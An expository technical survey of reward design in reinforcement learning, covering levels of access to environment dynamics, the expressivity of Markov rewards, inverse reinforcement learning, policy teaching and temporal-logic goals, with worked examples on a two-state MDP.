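# Specifying rewards in reinforcement learning when the environment's dynamics are known or hidden

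## Environments, rewards and degrees of access to the dynamics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots, power systems and, more recently, the training of large language models.

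The person who writes the reward function, the rule that produces the numerical rewards, may know a great deal about the environment or very little. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody has a complete description of how a wet cup slides through a robot's fingers. What the writer knows and what the learning program can find out for itself affect how far anyone can check a reward in advance and how much help the program needs from it.

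### A small decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives an example with two states, hard ground (A) and sand (B). In either state, the agent can move or stay.

| State | Action | Chance of A next | Chance of B next | Reward |
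|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A | stay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | move | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | stay | 0 | 1 | +1 |

There is food in the sand, so the agent earns reward only by staying there. The two columns of probabilities make up the transition function, written P(s′ | s, a) and also called the *dynamics*. States, actions and dynamics together form the *environment*. The reward column is separate, since someone chose those rewards and could have chosen different ones for the same environment.

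A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the sand forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

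The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

Under the policy "move when in A, stay when in B", the value of A satisfies V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × V(A) + 0.8 × 10), which gives about 8.78. Under a policy that always stays, V(A) is only 4.74, because the agent reaches the sand only by slipping, which has a one-in-ten chance at each step.

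The inner sum on the right requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics, while the policy, the reward and the discount factor do not. If moving out of A succeeded only one time in ten, the value of A under the better policy would drop from 8.78 to 4.74, even with the same reward. However, r(s,a) can also depend on the dynamics. Designers often score outcomes ("one point if the cup is upright after the push"), in which case the expected reward for an action is an average over what may happen next.

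When the model is known, as it is with the full table, finding the best policy is a computational problem and no longer a statistical one (*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical methods. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, one per state, and a computer can solve them directly. To find the best policy, value iteration replaces the average over actions with a maximum and applies the equations repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the number of sweeps needed depends on γ and the desired accuracy, while the number of states affects only the work per sweep.

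The same equations bound the effect of a small error in the reward. Chen and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, their optimal values differ by at most ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can change the optimal value by as much as 1.

### Five degrees of access

Outside textbooks the table is seldom to hand, and what people have in its place varies a good deal.

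The fullest access is to *equations or source code*. With these, a designer can look up the probability of every next state, compute the inner sum exactly and run value iteration. Board games are the standard example. The rules of backgammon fix the result of every move and the chance of every roll, but the opponent's replies are also part of the dynamics, so the description is complete only once the opponent's policy is fixed. Readable code is less convenient than a table. A physics engine has too many states to list, so value iteration over them is infeasible, but a designer can still read the code to learn which quantities a reward can use.

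A *queryable simulator*, which theorists call a generative model, accepts any state and action and returns one sampled next state. The transition probabilities stay hidden, but a learner can estimate them by querying the same state and action many times and counting the results, without first having to reach that state. Chen and colleagues show that a learner can estimate the value of a fixed policy in S states to within ε using on the order of S/((1−γ)³ε²) queries, up to logarithmic factors. The policy's transition matrix has S² entries, so the value estimates can be accurate even when there is far too little data to estimate the dynamics accurately.

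A physics engine such as MuJoCo comes close to this kind of access, because a program can write positions and velocities straight into memory. But as Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, the user would need to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are genuine frames of a video game.

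A *restorable simulator* avoids that difficulty because it returns only to states that an earlier run has reached. Saving a checkpoint is usually enough to implement one. With an Atari emulator, a learner can save the game in front of a dangerous jump and try the jump twenty times without replaying the level before each attempt. The learner cannot skip to a level that no run has entered. Theory papers call this local simulator access.

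With *episodes from a fixed start*, the learner also cannot save and restore states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reduces this black-box access to two functions: reset(), which returns the environment to its initial state, and step(a), which takes an action and returns the next state. To study a distant state, the learner has to reach it through its own actions every time. A program that learns to book train tickets on a test copy of a website has this kind of access. It can open a fresh session at the home page, but it cannot set the server to have one seat left.

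The last case is *one unbroken life*, the natural situation of a physical robot. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a setting where the start state is drawn only once. After a robot practises closing a door, it must open the door itself or a person must do so. Ordinary benchmarks leave out this labour by resetting the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, which means every few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues think a person might reasonably step in every few hours or days, or once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as when an arm pushes an object out of its own reach. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the single continuous lifetime is in a sense the default in the theory, yet benchmarks seldom include it. According to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*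 (2020), algorithms that do not need resets in principle have failed on hard tasks once researchers removed the resets.

Stronger access to the dynamics can always be used to imitate weaker access. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can draw samples from them, and someone who can restore an earlier state can choose not to. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that stronger access is also harder to obtain, with full descriptions the hardest to get and the weakest form available automatically through real-world interaction.

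Some forms of access don't fit on this scale. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, also study learners that can start from states drawn at random from a broad, fixed distribution, without choosing the individual state. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner uses recorded past experience and doesn't interact with the environment.

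### Known to whom?

The *designer* writes the reward, the *learning algorithm* searches for a policy, and the *agent* is the policy that acts. Any of the three may be a program, and they often differ in their access to the dynamics. Saying that the dynamics are known is therefore incomplete without saying which of them has access.

An automated designer in *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) receives the complete environment code, including the test for success, and writes a training reward from it, but the trained control policy does not read the code. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for a designer who also observes more than the agent does, as when an engineer watches a robot on an overhead camera that the robot lacks. A simulator may also use information that it does not pass on to the learning algorithm. In *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026),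 the simulator uses the true transition probabilities to draw the combined result of many queries at once. The learning algorithm receives only the counts, which have the same distribution as if the simulator had answered each query separately.

A training algorithm may have access to a simulator that the trained agent lacks. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, search ahead through simulated moves while they play, so they need a simulator after training too. Yin and colleagues restore earlier states only during training, then test the policy without the simulator. A household robot has to work that way, because it can't return a real kitchen to an earlier state.

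*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a case that matters for safety, in which an agent starts out ignorant of its environment and learns the dynamics over time. Its reward is a proxy that only approximates the designer's preferences, and the proxy gets no closer to them as the agent learns.

The reward function can also be known or hidden, and papers differ on this, not always explicitly. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the full reward function and has to discover only the dynamics, whereas Yin and colleagues treat both as unknown. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) argue that the usual practice of hiding the reward wastes information, because in most applications a person has programmed the reward and the learner could see the code and use its structure. Their reward machines are reward functions with a small memory. The reward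 can also be hidden when the dynamics are known, as when a person scores finished games of a known board game by taste.

### What "model-free" means

A common shortcut takes "model-free reinforcement learning" to mean learning in an unknown environment. The term describes the algorithm. Q-learning, the best-known example, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed step to a state s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards a new target:

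$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Q-learning uses one sampled next state instead of summing over all possible next states, so it doesn't need to store the transition probabilities. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores 10,000 numbers, while a transition table would hold 10 million. Chen and colleagues define "model-free" by this saving in memory, and they devote a chapter to Q-learning on a queryable simulator, where every state can be inspected. Model-based algorithms can also work in a hidden environment by estimating the dynamics from experience and then planning with the estimate.

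Definitions of "model-free" vary. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for algorithms that cannot choose which state to query, and by that definition Q-learning on a queryable simulator would count as model-based. Defining the term by what an algorithm stores is more useful for thinking about access, because it separates storage from what the environment permits. The two often do not match in practice. Yin and colleagues remark that most reinforcement learning algorithms train on simulators but interact with them as if they were the real world, leaving the ability to restore states unused.

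### The two jobs of a reward

A reward function defines the task by determining which policies count as good. It also provides the signal the algorithm learns from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) covers both roles and describes how a teacher can replace an original reward that is nearly always zero with a more informative one to speed up learning.

Once the training reward can change in this way, something else has to say what success is. *RDA* (2026) makes the separation formal. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward R and produces a policy, and a score S judges how well that policy carries out an instruction I. The designer looks for

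$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R}\; S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

R affects the score, here called the *task score*, only through L and E. The best training reward therefore depends on the algorithm and its access to the dynamics, even when the instruction and the task score stay fixed.

Better access to the dynamics most directly reduces the need for rewards that guide learning. In the two-state example, value iteration needs no such guidance. The first sweep gives B a value of 1, and the second passes 0.72 of it back to A. A learner restricted to episodes receives no reward until it happens to reach the sand and stay there. That happens soon with two states, but if success required twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, random attempts would take about a million episodes on average to find the first reward. Designers respond with *reward shaping*, which adds terms that reward progress,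 or with bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states.

Access to the dynamics has a more limited role in defining the task. A designer can't learn from a transition table whether eating in the sand was the right thing to ask for, but can use it to work out what a given reward will produce before any agent acts on it. This includes the side effects of rewards added to guide the agent. Suppose the designer adds 2 points for every attempt to move out of A, to hurry the agent towards the food. By the Bellman equation, staying in B is still worth 10, and trying to leave to collect the bonus again is worth 9.66, so the agent stays and eats. If the sand were firm and leaving B always succeeded, leaving would be worth 10.10, and the best policy would be to walk back and forth for the bonus instead of eating. The reward is the same in both cases. A designer with the table can discover the difference by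 solving two equations, while a designer with only episodes has to train an agent and watch what it does.

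## Constructing and inferring rewards when the dynamics are known

A designer with the transition table can work out what a given reward will make an agent do. The designer can also work backwards from the desired behaviour to a reward that produces it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a reward exists and how to compute it. They imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a *Markov reward*. Such a reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but on nothing earlier.

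### Stating a task without a reward

Alice must state the task before she can ask whether a reward captures it. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether an agent that waits at the start forever is better than one that walks into the fire.

Alice can describe the task in any of three forms. She can list the acceptable policies, which makes all others unacceptable. She can rank policies, for instance as great, good or to be avoided, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. She might rank a run that reaches the goal safely within thirty steps above one that takes longer.

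In the *reward-design problem*, the input is an environment, a discount factor, a start state and a task in one of these forms. The output is a Markov reward that realises the task, or a report that none exists. A reward realises a list of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the start state and every other deterministic policy has a lower value. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, provided each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

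### Solving for the reward

The method of Abel and colleagues begins by counting how often an agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots$$

Here p_t(s,a) is the chance that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a after t steps.

The value of a policy is then the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its count:

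$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. Once the designer has computed them, a policy's value is a linear function of the unknown rewards, and each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is a linear inequality in those rewards.

The environment with hard ground (A) and sand (B) gives an example. With γ = 0.9 and a start on hard ground, an agent that heads for the sand and stays there makes 1.22 discounted moves out of A and 8.78 discounted stays in B. An agent that always stays put makes 5.26 discounted stays in A and 4.74 in B. To make heading for the sand the better policy, the rewards must satisfy

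$$1.22\, r(A,\text{move}) + 8.78\, r(B,\text{stay}) \;>\; 5.26\, r(A,\text{stay}) + 4.74\, r(B,\text{stay})$$

A linear program finds numbers that satisfy such inequalities while maximising a linear quantity, here the margin ε by which the acceptable policies beat the others. The rewards need a cap on their size, since doubling them all would double the margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the program has found a reward that realises the task, and if it is zero, no Markov reward does.

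Comparing every pair of policies would take too long. The grid has nine squares where the agent chooses among four directions, so there are 262,144 deterministic policies. The algorithm therefore compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. On the grid, each acceptable policy has at most 27 such neighbours.

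Constraining the neighbours is enough because of a classical result about policy improvement. Any policy that is not optimal can be turned into an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, none of which makes it worse. Suppose the program has placed every neighbour below every acceptable policy. An improving path that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, since it would have to pass through a neighbour, so the optimal policy is acceptable. An improving path from any unacceptable policy must therefore pass through a neighbour to reach the optimum. The unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is also worse than every acceptable policy.

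Rankings of policies need one inequality per comparison. Rankings of trajectories are even simpler, because the return of a given trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards and involves no probabilities. Alice could write the inequalities for trajectories without the transition table. She would still need the table to find out which policy the resulting reward favours, because a policy can produce many trajectories with different probabilities.

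All three versions run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the input size, provided that rewards can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a given set of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

However, the construction requires Alice to already know which policies are acceptable, and someone who knows that can often run one of them directly without any learning. The construction is most useful for testing what rewards can express, and for cases where Alice knows the environment in detail but Bob can learn only from rewards.

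### A task with no Markov reward

Suppose a delivery robot passes through two corridors in turn, forever, and can keep left or right in each. Its owner wants it to keep to the same side in both and doesn't mind which side. The corridors alternate whatever the robot does, so its actions have no effect on the transitions. With γ = 0.9, every policy makes 5.26 discounted visits to corridor 1, where the robot starts, and 4.74 to corridor 2. If L₁ is the reward for keeping left in corridor 1, and so on, the four deterministic policies have these values:

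| Corridor 1, corridor 2 | Value | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 5.26 L₁ + 4.74 L₂ | yes |
| right, right | 5.26 R₁ + 4.74 R₂ | yes |
| left, right | 5.26 L₁ + 4.74 R₂ | no |
| right, left | 5.26 R₁ + 4.74 L₂ | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each sum contains every reward once. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable total would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards can realise the task, even in the looser version.

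Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one state. They show that no other transition function or discount factor would help. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal in each corridor, so any combination of them is optimal too.

The right choice in corridor 2 depends on what the robot did in corridor 1, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. A reward that also depended on the last side used would solve this. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and goals in temporal logic can both express a policy ordering of this kind, while Markov rewards cannot.

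Another remedy, from Miura (2023), *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, is to give the agent a vector of rewards and accept a policy if its value in every component reaches a set threshold. Two components are enough for the mirror-image task. The agent receives (1, −1) each time it takes action 2 and (0, 0) for action 1, and the thresholds are 2 and −8. The discounted count of action 2 must therefore lie between 2 and 8. Always taking action 1 gives 0 and always taking action 2 gives 10, so both policies fail, while the two mixed policies pass.

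Miura's proof can be read geometrically, with each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts and a reward with a threshold as a flat cut through the space of these points. In the corridor example, the four policies are the corners of a parallelogram. The acceptable ones are at opposite corners, so a single cut cannot separate them from the rest, but two parallel cuts can enclose the diagonal between them. Miura proves that some set of cuts always separates acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one.

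This solution fails to exclude some policies that choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin in each corridor has visit counts halfway between those of "always left" and "always right", so any thresholds that admit both of those policies also admit the coin-tosser, even though it is on different sides half the time. Under Miura's general condition, thresholds can exclude an unacceptable policy only if it is not an average of acceptable ones. *Convex reinforcement learning* scores a policy by a nonlinear function of its visit counts, which lets designers specify more kinds of objectives, but according to *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) it still has inherent limitations.

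How serious these limits are depends on how much a reward has to express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any deterministic policy, a designer can find a Markov reward that makes it optimal. They think this standard is too weak, because learning algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies they do find.

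By that stricter standard, a reward cannot express many common objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It generally cannot express "put safety first and use speed to break ties", "do as well as possible on the worst objective" or "maximise speed subject to a minimum level of safety". Nor can it express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They reach a similar result for most tasks that depend on what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start.

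### How often a reward exists

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and ran their algorithm on 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting. Some lists had no reward in nearly every setting. The share of lists with a reward was higher under the looser version, and it fell as the lists grew longer and as the policies on a list became less alike. They caution that these trends may be specific to their environments. Random lists also differ from tasks that people choose, so the fractions are weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

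They also trained Q-learning on the grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Some runs used the standard reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, and the others used a reward that the linear program had computed from two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies steer at right angles to the direction of progress and rely on slipping to move forward. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, learners with the computed reward soon matched one of the cautious policies, while those with the standard reward ended slightly short of a match. Learners were scored on closeness to the cautious policies, which favours the reward built from them, and the paper does not claim that either reward is better in general.

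### One reward for several environments

A designer may not know which environment the agent will face. If the possible environments share the same states and actions, Abel and colleagues combine the inequalities from all of them into one linear program, which either finds a reward that works in every environment or shows that none exists. They also prove that there can be no such reward even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

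Their example has two rooms, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. The task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one version of the building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. The required presses therefore always lead to room 1, and a reward of +1 for being in room 1 and −1 for being in room 2 gets the agent to make them. In the other version, the buttons have opposite effects, so the same presses lead to room 2 and the rewards have to be reversed. No single assignment of rewards to rooms works in both versions.

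The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. In this example, a reward for pressing the right button in each room would work in both buildings, though the authors suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that also depend on the action. The conflict also comes from stating the task as a set of button presses. If Alice really wants the agent to be in room 1, a reward for being there is correct in both buildings, but the agent has to press different buttons to earn it. The designer therefore has to decide which part of the behaviour should stay the same when the dynamics change.

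### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The same inequalities can help an observer who sees the behaviour and wants to know the reward behind it. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and let P_π(s) and P_a(s) be the next-state probabilities from state s under the observed action and under another action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

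$$\big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Multiplying the inverse matrix by R gives the value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under any other.

Suppose someone watches an agent in the two-state environment move whenever it is on hard ground and stay whenever it is in the sand. All the inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer learns that the reward for the sand is at least as high as the reward for the hard ground, but not how much higher it is.

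The conclusion also depends on the dynamics. If the effects of "move" and "stay" were swapped, the same observed choices would lead to R(A) ≥ R(B). An observer who knows which actions the agent takes but not their effects cannot tell which of the two states it prefers.

Even when the dynamics are known, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities and makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell's linear program avoids this solution by maximising the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, with a penalty for large rewards. This yields a usable reward, but the observer's preferences, not the behaviour, determine the choice among the remaining candidates.

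Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much freedom remains for a demonstrator that acts with some randomness. Their demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, weighted by λ. It takes good actions more often than bad ones but takes every action sometimes, so its choices carry information about how much better one action is than another. Even so, for any function v of the states, the reward

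$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

leads to exactly the same behaviour π. With two states and two actions there are four unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only two independent numbers, one for each state. The other two remain free.

This freedom matters when someone uses the inferred reward in a different environment. Setting v to zero gives a reward that depends only on how often the demonstrator took each action. This reward fits the original behaviour perfectly, but if the controls were swapped, an agent trained on it would keep pressing the same buttons and walk away from the food.

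*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this problem. For a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators behave, a reward inferred under one transition function may have the wrong optimal policies under another. Even a small change in the discount factor can cause the same failure.

### Behaviour under different dynamics

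An observer can narrow down the candidate rewards by watching an agent pursue the same goals in a second environment. A person who walks to a café may want coffee or may just like the street. If they take an unpleasant detour when the street is closed, wanting coffee becomes the better explanation.

In Cao and colleagues' analysis, each of the two environments has its own unknown function v, but the reward must be the same in both. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives one equation for every state and action, with two unknowns per state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Two demonstrators with different discount factors can also make this possible, because they weigh the same future rewards differently. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and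 small errors in the observed action frequencies can produce large errors in the reward.

The result assumes that the observer knows each demonstrator's exact action probabilities, which would take unlimited data. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three demonstrators. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works with a finite number of demonstrations and gives conditions under which two demonstrators with sufficiently different dynamics yield a reward that transfers to any other dynamics. With a single demonstrator, the conditions ensure transfer only under small changes to the original environment.

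An observer who can choose the environments needs fewer of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can have the demonstrator act in any environment. The number of environments needed to determine a reward on d states to accuracy ε then grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. Few real observers can choose any environment they like, but many can move obstacles or change a simulator's settings.

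*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) tested this more modest kind of choice. Its learner keeps a range of rewards that fit the behaviour so far. For each available environment, it finds the policy that does best on average across those rewards and calculates how much worse, on average, that policy does than one chosen knowing the true reward. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this gap is largest.

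In one test, an expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava, and the learner could add or move walls between rounds. In a fixed maze the expert always went to the same goal, so more demonstrations could not have revealed the other two. When the learner chose the walls, it located all three goals and most of the lava after two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Randomly placed walls did worse, and some blocked the expert's way completely, which made the demonstration useless.

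The next experiments used a continuous maze and three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, where the learner could run simulators but had no table of transitions. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows average performance in ten environments where the expert had never acted, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
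|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Inferred reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Imitation by matching the expert's behaviour (GAIL) | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Imitation by copying actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using varied environments helped on all three robots. Choosing the environments carefully helped further in the maze and on Swimmer, but random choices did about as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, plain imitation beat every inferred reward because the expert's movements still worked after changes to gravity and the robot's body. If the right actions barely change with the dynamics, copying them avoids the errors that come with inferring a reward and training a new policy on it.

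In the maze, extra demonstrations in a single environment brought no significant improvement. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar limit in theory. Its method chooses among a set of environments and returns a reward. The bound on that reward's worst-case loss across the set shrinks in proportion to the total number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. However, the bound stops improving beyond a certain number of demonstrations per round, because an environment's dynamics limit how much any behaviour in it can reveal about the reward.

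### When the transition probabilities are estimates

An observer without the transition table can estimate it from recorded experience and use the estimates in the inequalities instead of the true probabilities. The resulting reward may not make the expert's policy optimal in the real environment.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the risk of inferring a wrong reward from estimated dynamics depends on a margin β, the largest amount by which the observed actions can beat all others under a reward of fixed total size. If the errors in the coefficients of the inequalities are no larger than β/2, the reward their method finds is correct for the true dynamics. In some environments, any non-constant reward can at best tie the expert's policy with another. The margin is then zero, and no finite amount of data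 is enough, because the slightest error can change whether the estimated inequalities have a useful solution.

For n states and k actions, the number of samples the method needs grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β². In tests with five states, five actions and β of about 0.0032, that is roughly eight million samples, ignoring constant factors. With about that much data, the method succeeded on almost all of thirty random problems, while Ng and Russell's linear program succeeded far less often. The method requires every observed action to be better than the alternatives by a clear margin, so it can tolerate some error in the estimates.

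These tests used a discount factor of γ = 0.1, so the agent hardly looked beyond the next step. The guarantee needs many more samples for tasks in which the agent has to plan ahead, because the required number contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is about 1.5 at γ = 0.1 but 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

Another analysis bounds the error in the reward itself. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the bound for several agents, and for one agent it has the same form. If the observer has identified the expert's actions correctly, then for every reward that fits the true environment, some reward that fits the estimated one differs from it by at most

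$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big| V(s')\,\big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big) \big|$$

Here P̂ is the estimated transition function and V is the value of each state to the expert. Errors in the dynamics matter more when they involve valuable states. In the two-state example, suppose the observer puts the chance of successfully moving out of A at 75% when it is actually 80%. With values of 8.78 and 10, the bound is about 0.85, nearly as large as the reward of 1 for the food. The bound guarantees only that a good reward is among the candidates, so the observer still has to choose one.

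Some errors in an inferred reward don't lead to worse behaviour, so *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluates the reward by the policy it produces. It separates the loss caused by misestimating the transitions from the loss caused by misestimating the expert's behaviour. All these methods infer a reward from the expert's behaviour, whereas the related method of inverse reward design infers it from a reward that a designer has already written.

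### Policy teaching

In *policy teaching*, a designer tries to change the behaviour of an agent that already has a reward by altering that reward as little as possible. Suppose the designer wants the agent in the two-state environment to stay on hard ground and can add a bonus for each step there. The Bellman equation gives the smallest sufficient bonus as about 0.77 per step, compared with the reward of 1 that the agent earns in the sand. If moving out of A succeeded only one time in ten, moving and staying would have the same effect, and any positive bonus would be enough. The smallest sufficient change therefore depends on the dynamics even when the original reward and the desired policy are the same. The problem is harder when several policies would satisfy the designer. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) proves that the size of the smallest sufficient change then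 cannot be computed efficiently in general, even with known dynamics. Its algorithms use bounds based on the value of each action to find a policy that requires only a small change. *Reward Advancement* (2019) computes the smallest additional rewards with a version of value iteration and, where the transition probabilities are missing, replaces the expected values with averages over recorded trajectories. Those averages are least reliable for actions the agent has rarely taken, which may be the ones the designer wants to encourage.

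## Turning a goal into a reward when transition probabilities are unknown

Without the transition table, a designer cannot compute visit counts or use the inequalities that depend on them, but may still know what the agent should achieve, such as reaching a depot or staying out of a fire. Researchers have looked for ways to convert such goals into rewards automatically. The conversion cannot use the transition probabilities, so the reward has to lead to the right behaviour whatever they are.

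### Goals in temporal logic

Much of this work states goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing what happens over time. Computer scientists first used it to verify that systems behave correctly. A formula combines statements that are true or false in each state, such as "goal" or "fire", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
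| X a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | a is true eventually |
| G a | a is true always |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true, which must happen |
| G F a | a is true infinitely often |
| F G a | from some point on, a is true forever |

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write some familiar control tasks in this notation. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up. A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so the natural score for a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Theorists often work with a slightly larger class, the ω-regular goals, which includes everything a finite automaton can check on an infinite run.

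A reward for such a goal often needs memory, which a *reward machine* provides. It has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state. After each transition in the environment, one rule gives the reward and another gives the next memory state, both based on the transition and the current memory state. For the goal "reach A, then B", the memory state only needs to record whether the agent has reached A. Combining the environment state and the memory state into one state makes the reward Markov, so a learner can use ordinary algorithms.

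### The best policy when the probabilities are known

A designer who knows the probabilities can do without a reward. *Synthesis* directly computes the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

A program first translates the formula into an automaton that tracks the run's progress towards the goal. It then forms the *product* of the environment and the automaton, in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. Next, it searches the product for *accepting end components*. These are groups of states, each with some permitted actions, that the agent never leaves as long as it takes only those actions. Within a component, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it satisfies the goal if it keeps using all the permitted actions. With probability 1, any run that satisfies the goal eventually enters such a component and stays there. The program then finds the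 policy with the highest probability of reaching one.

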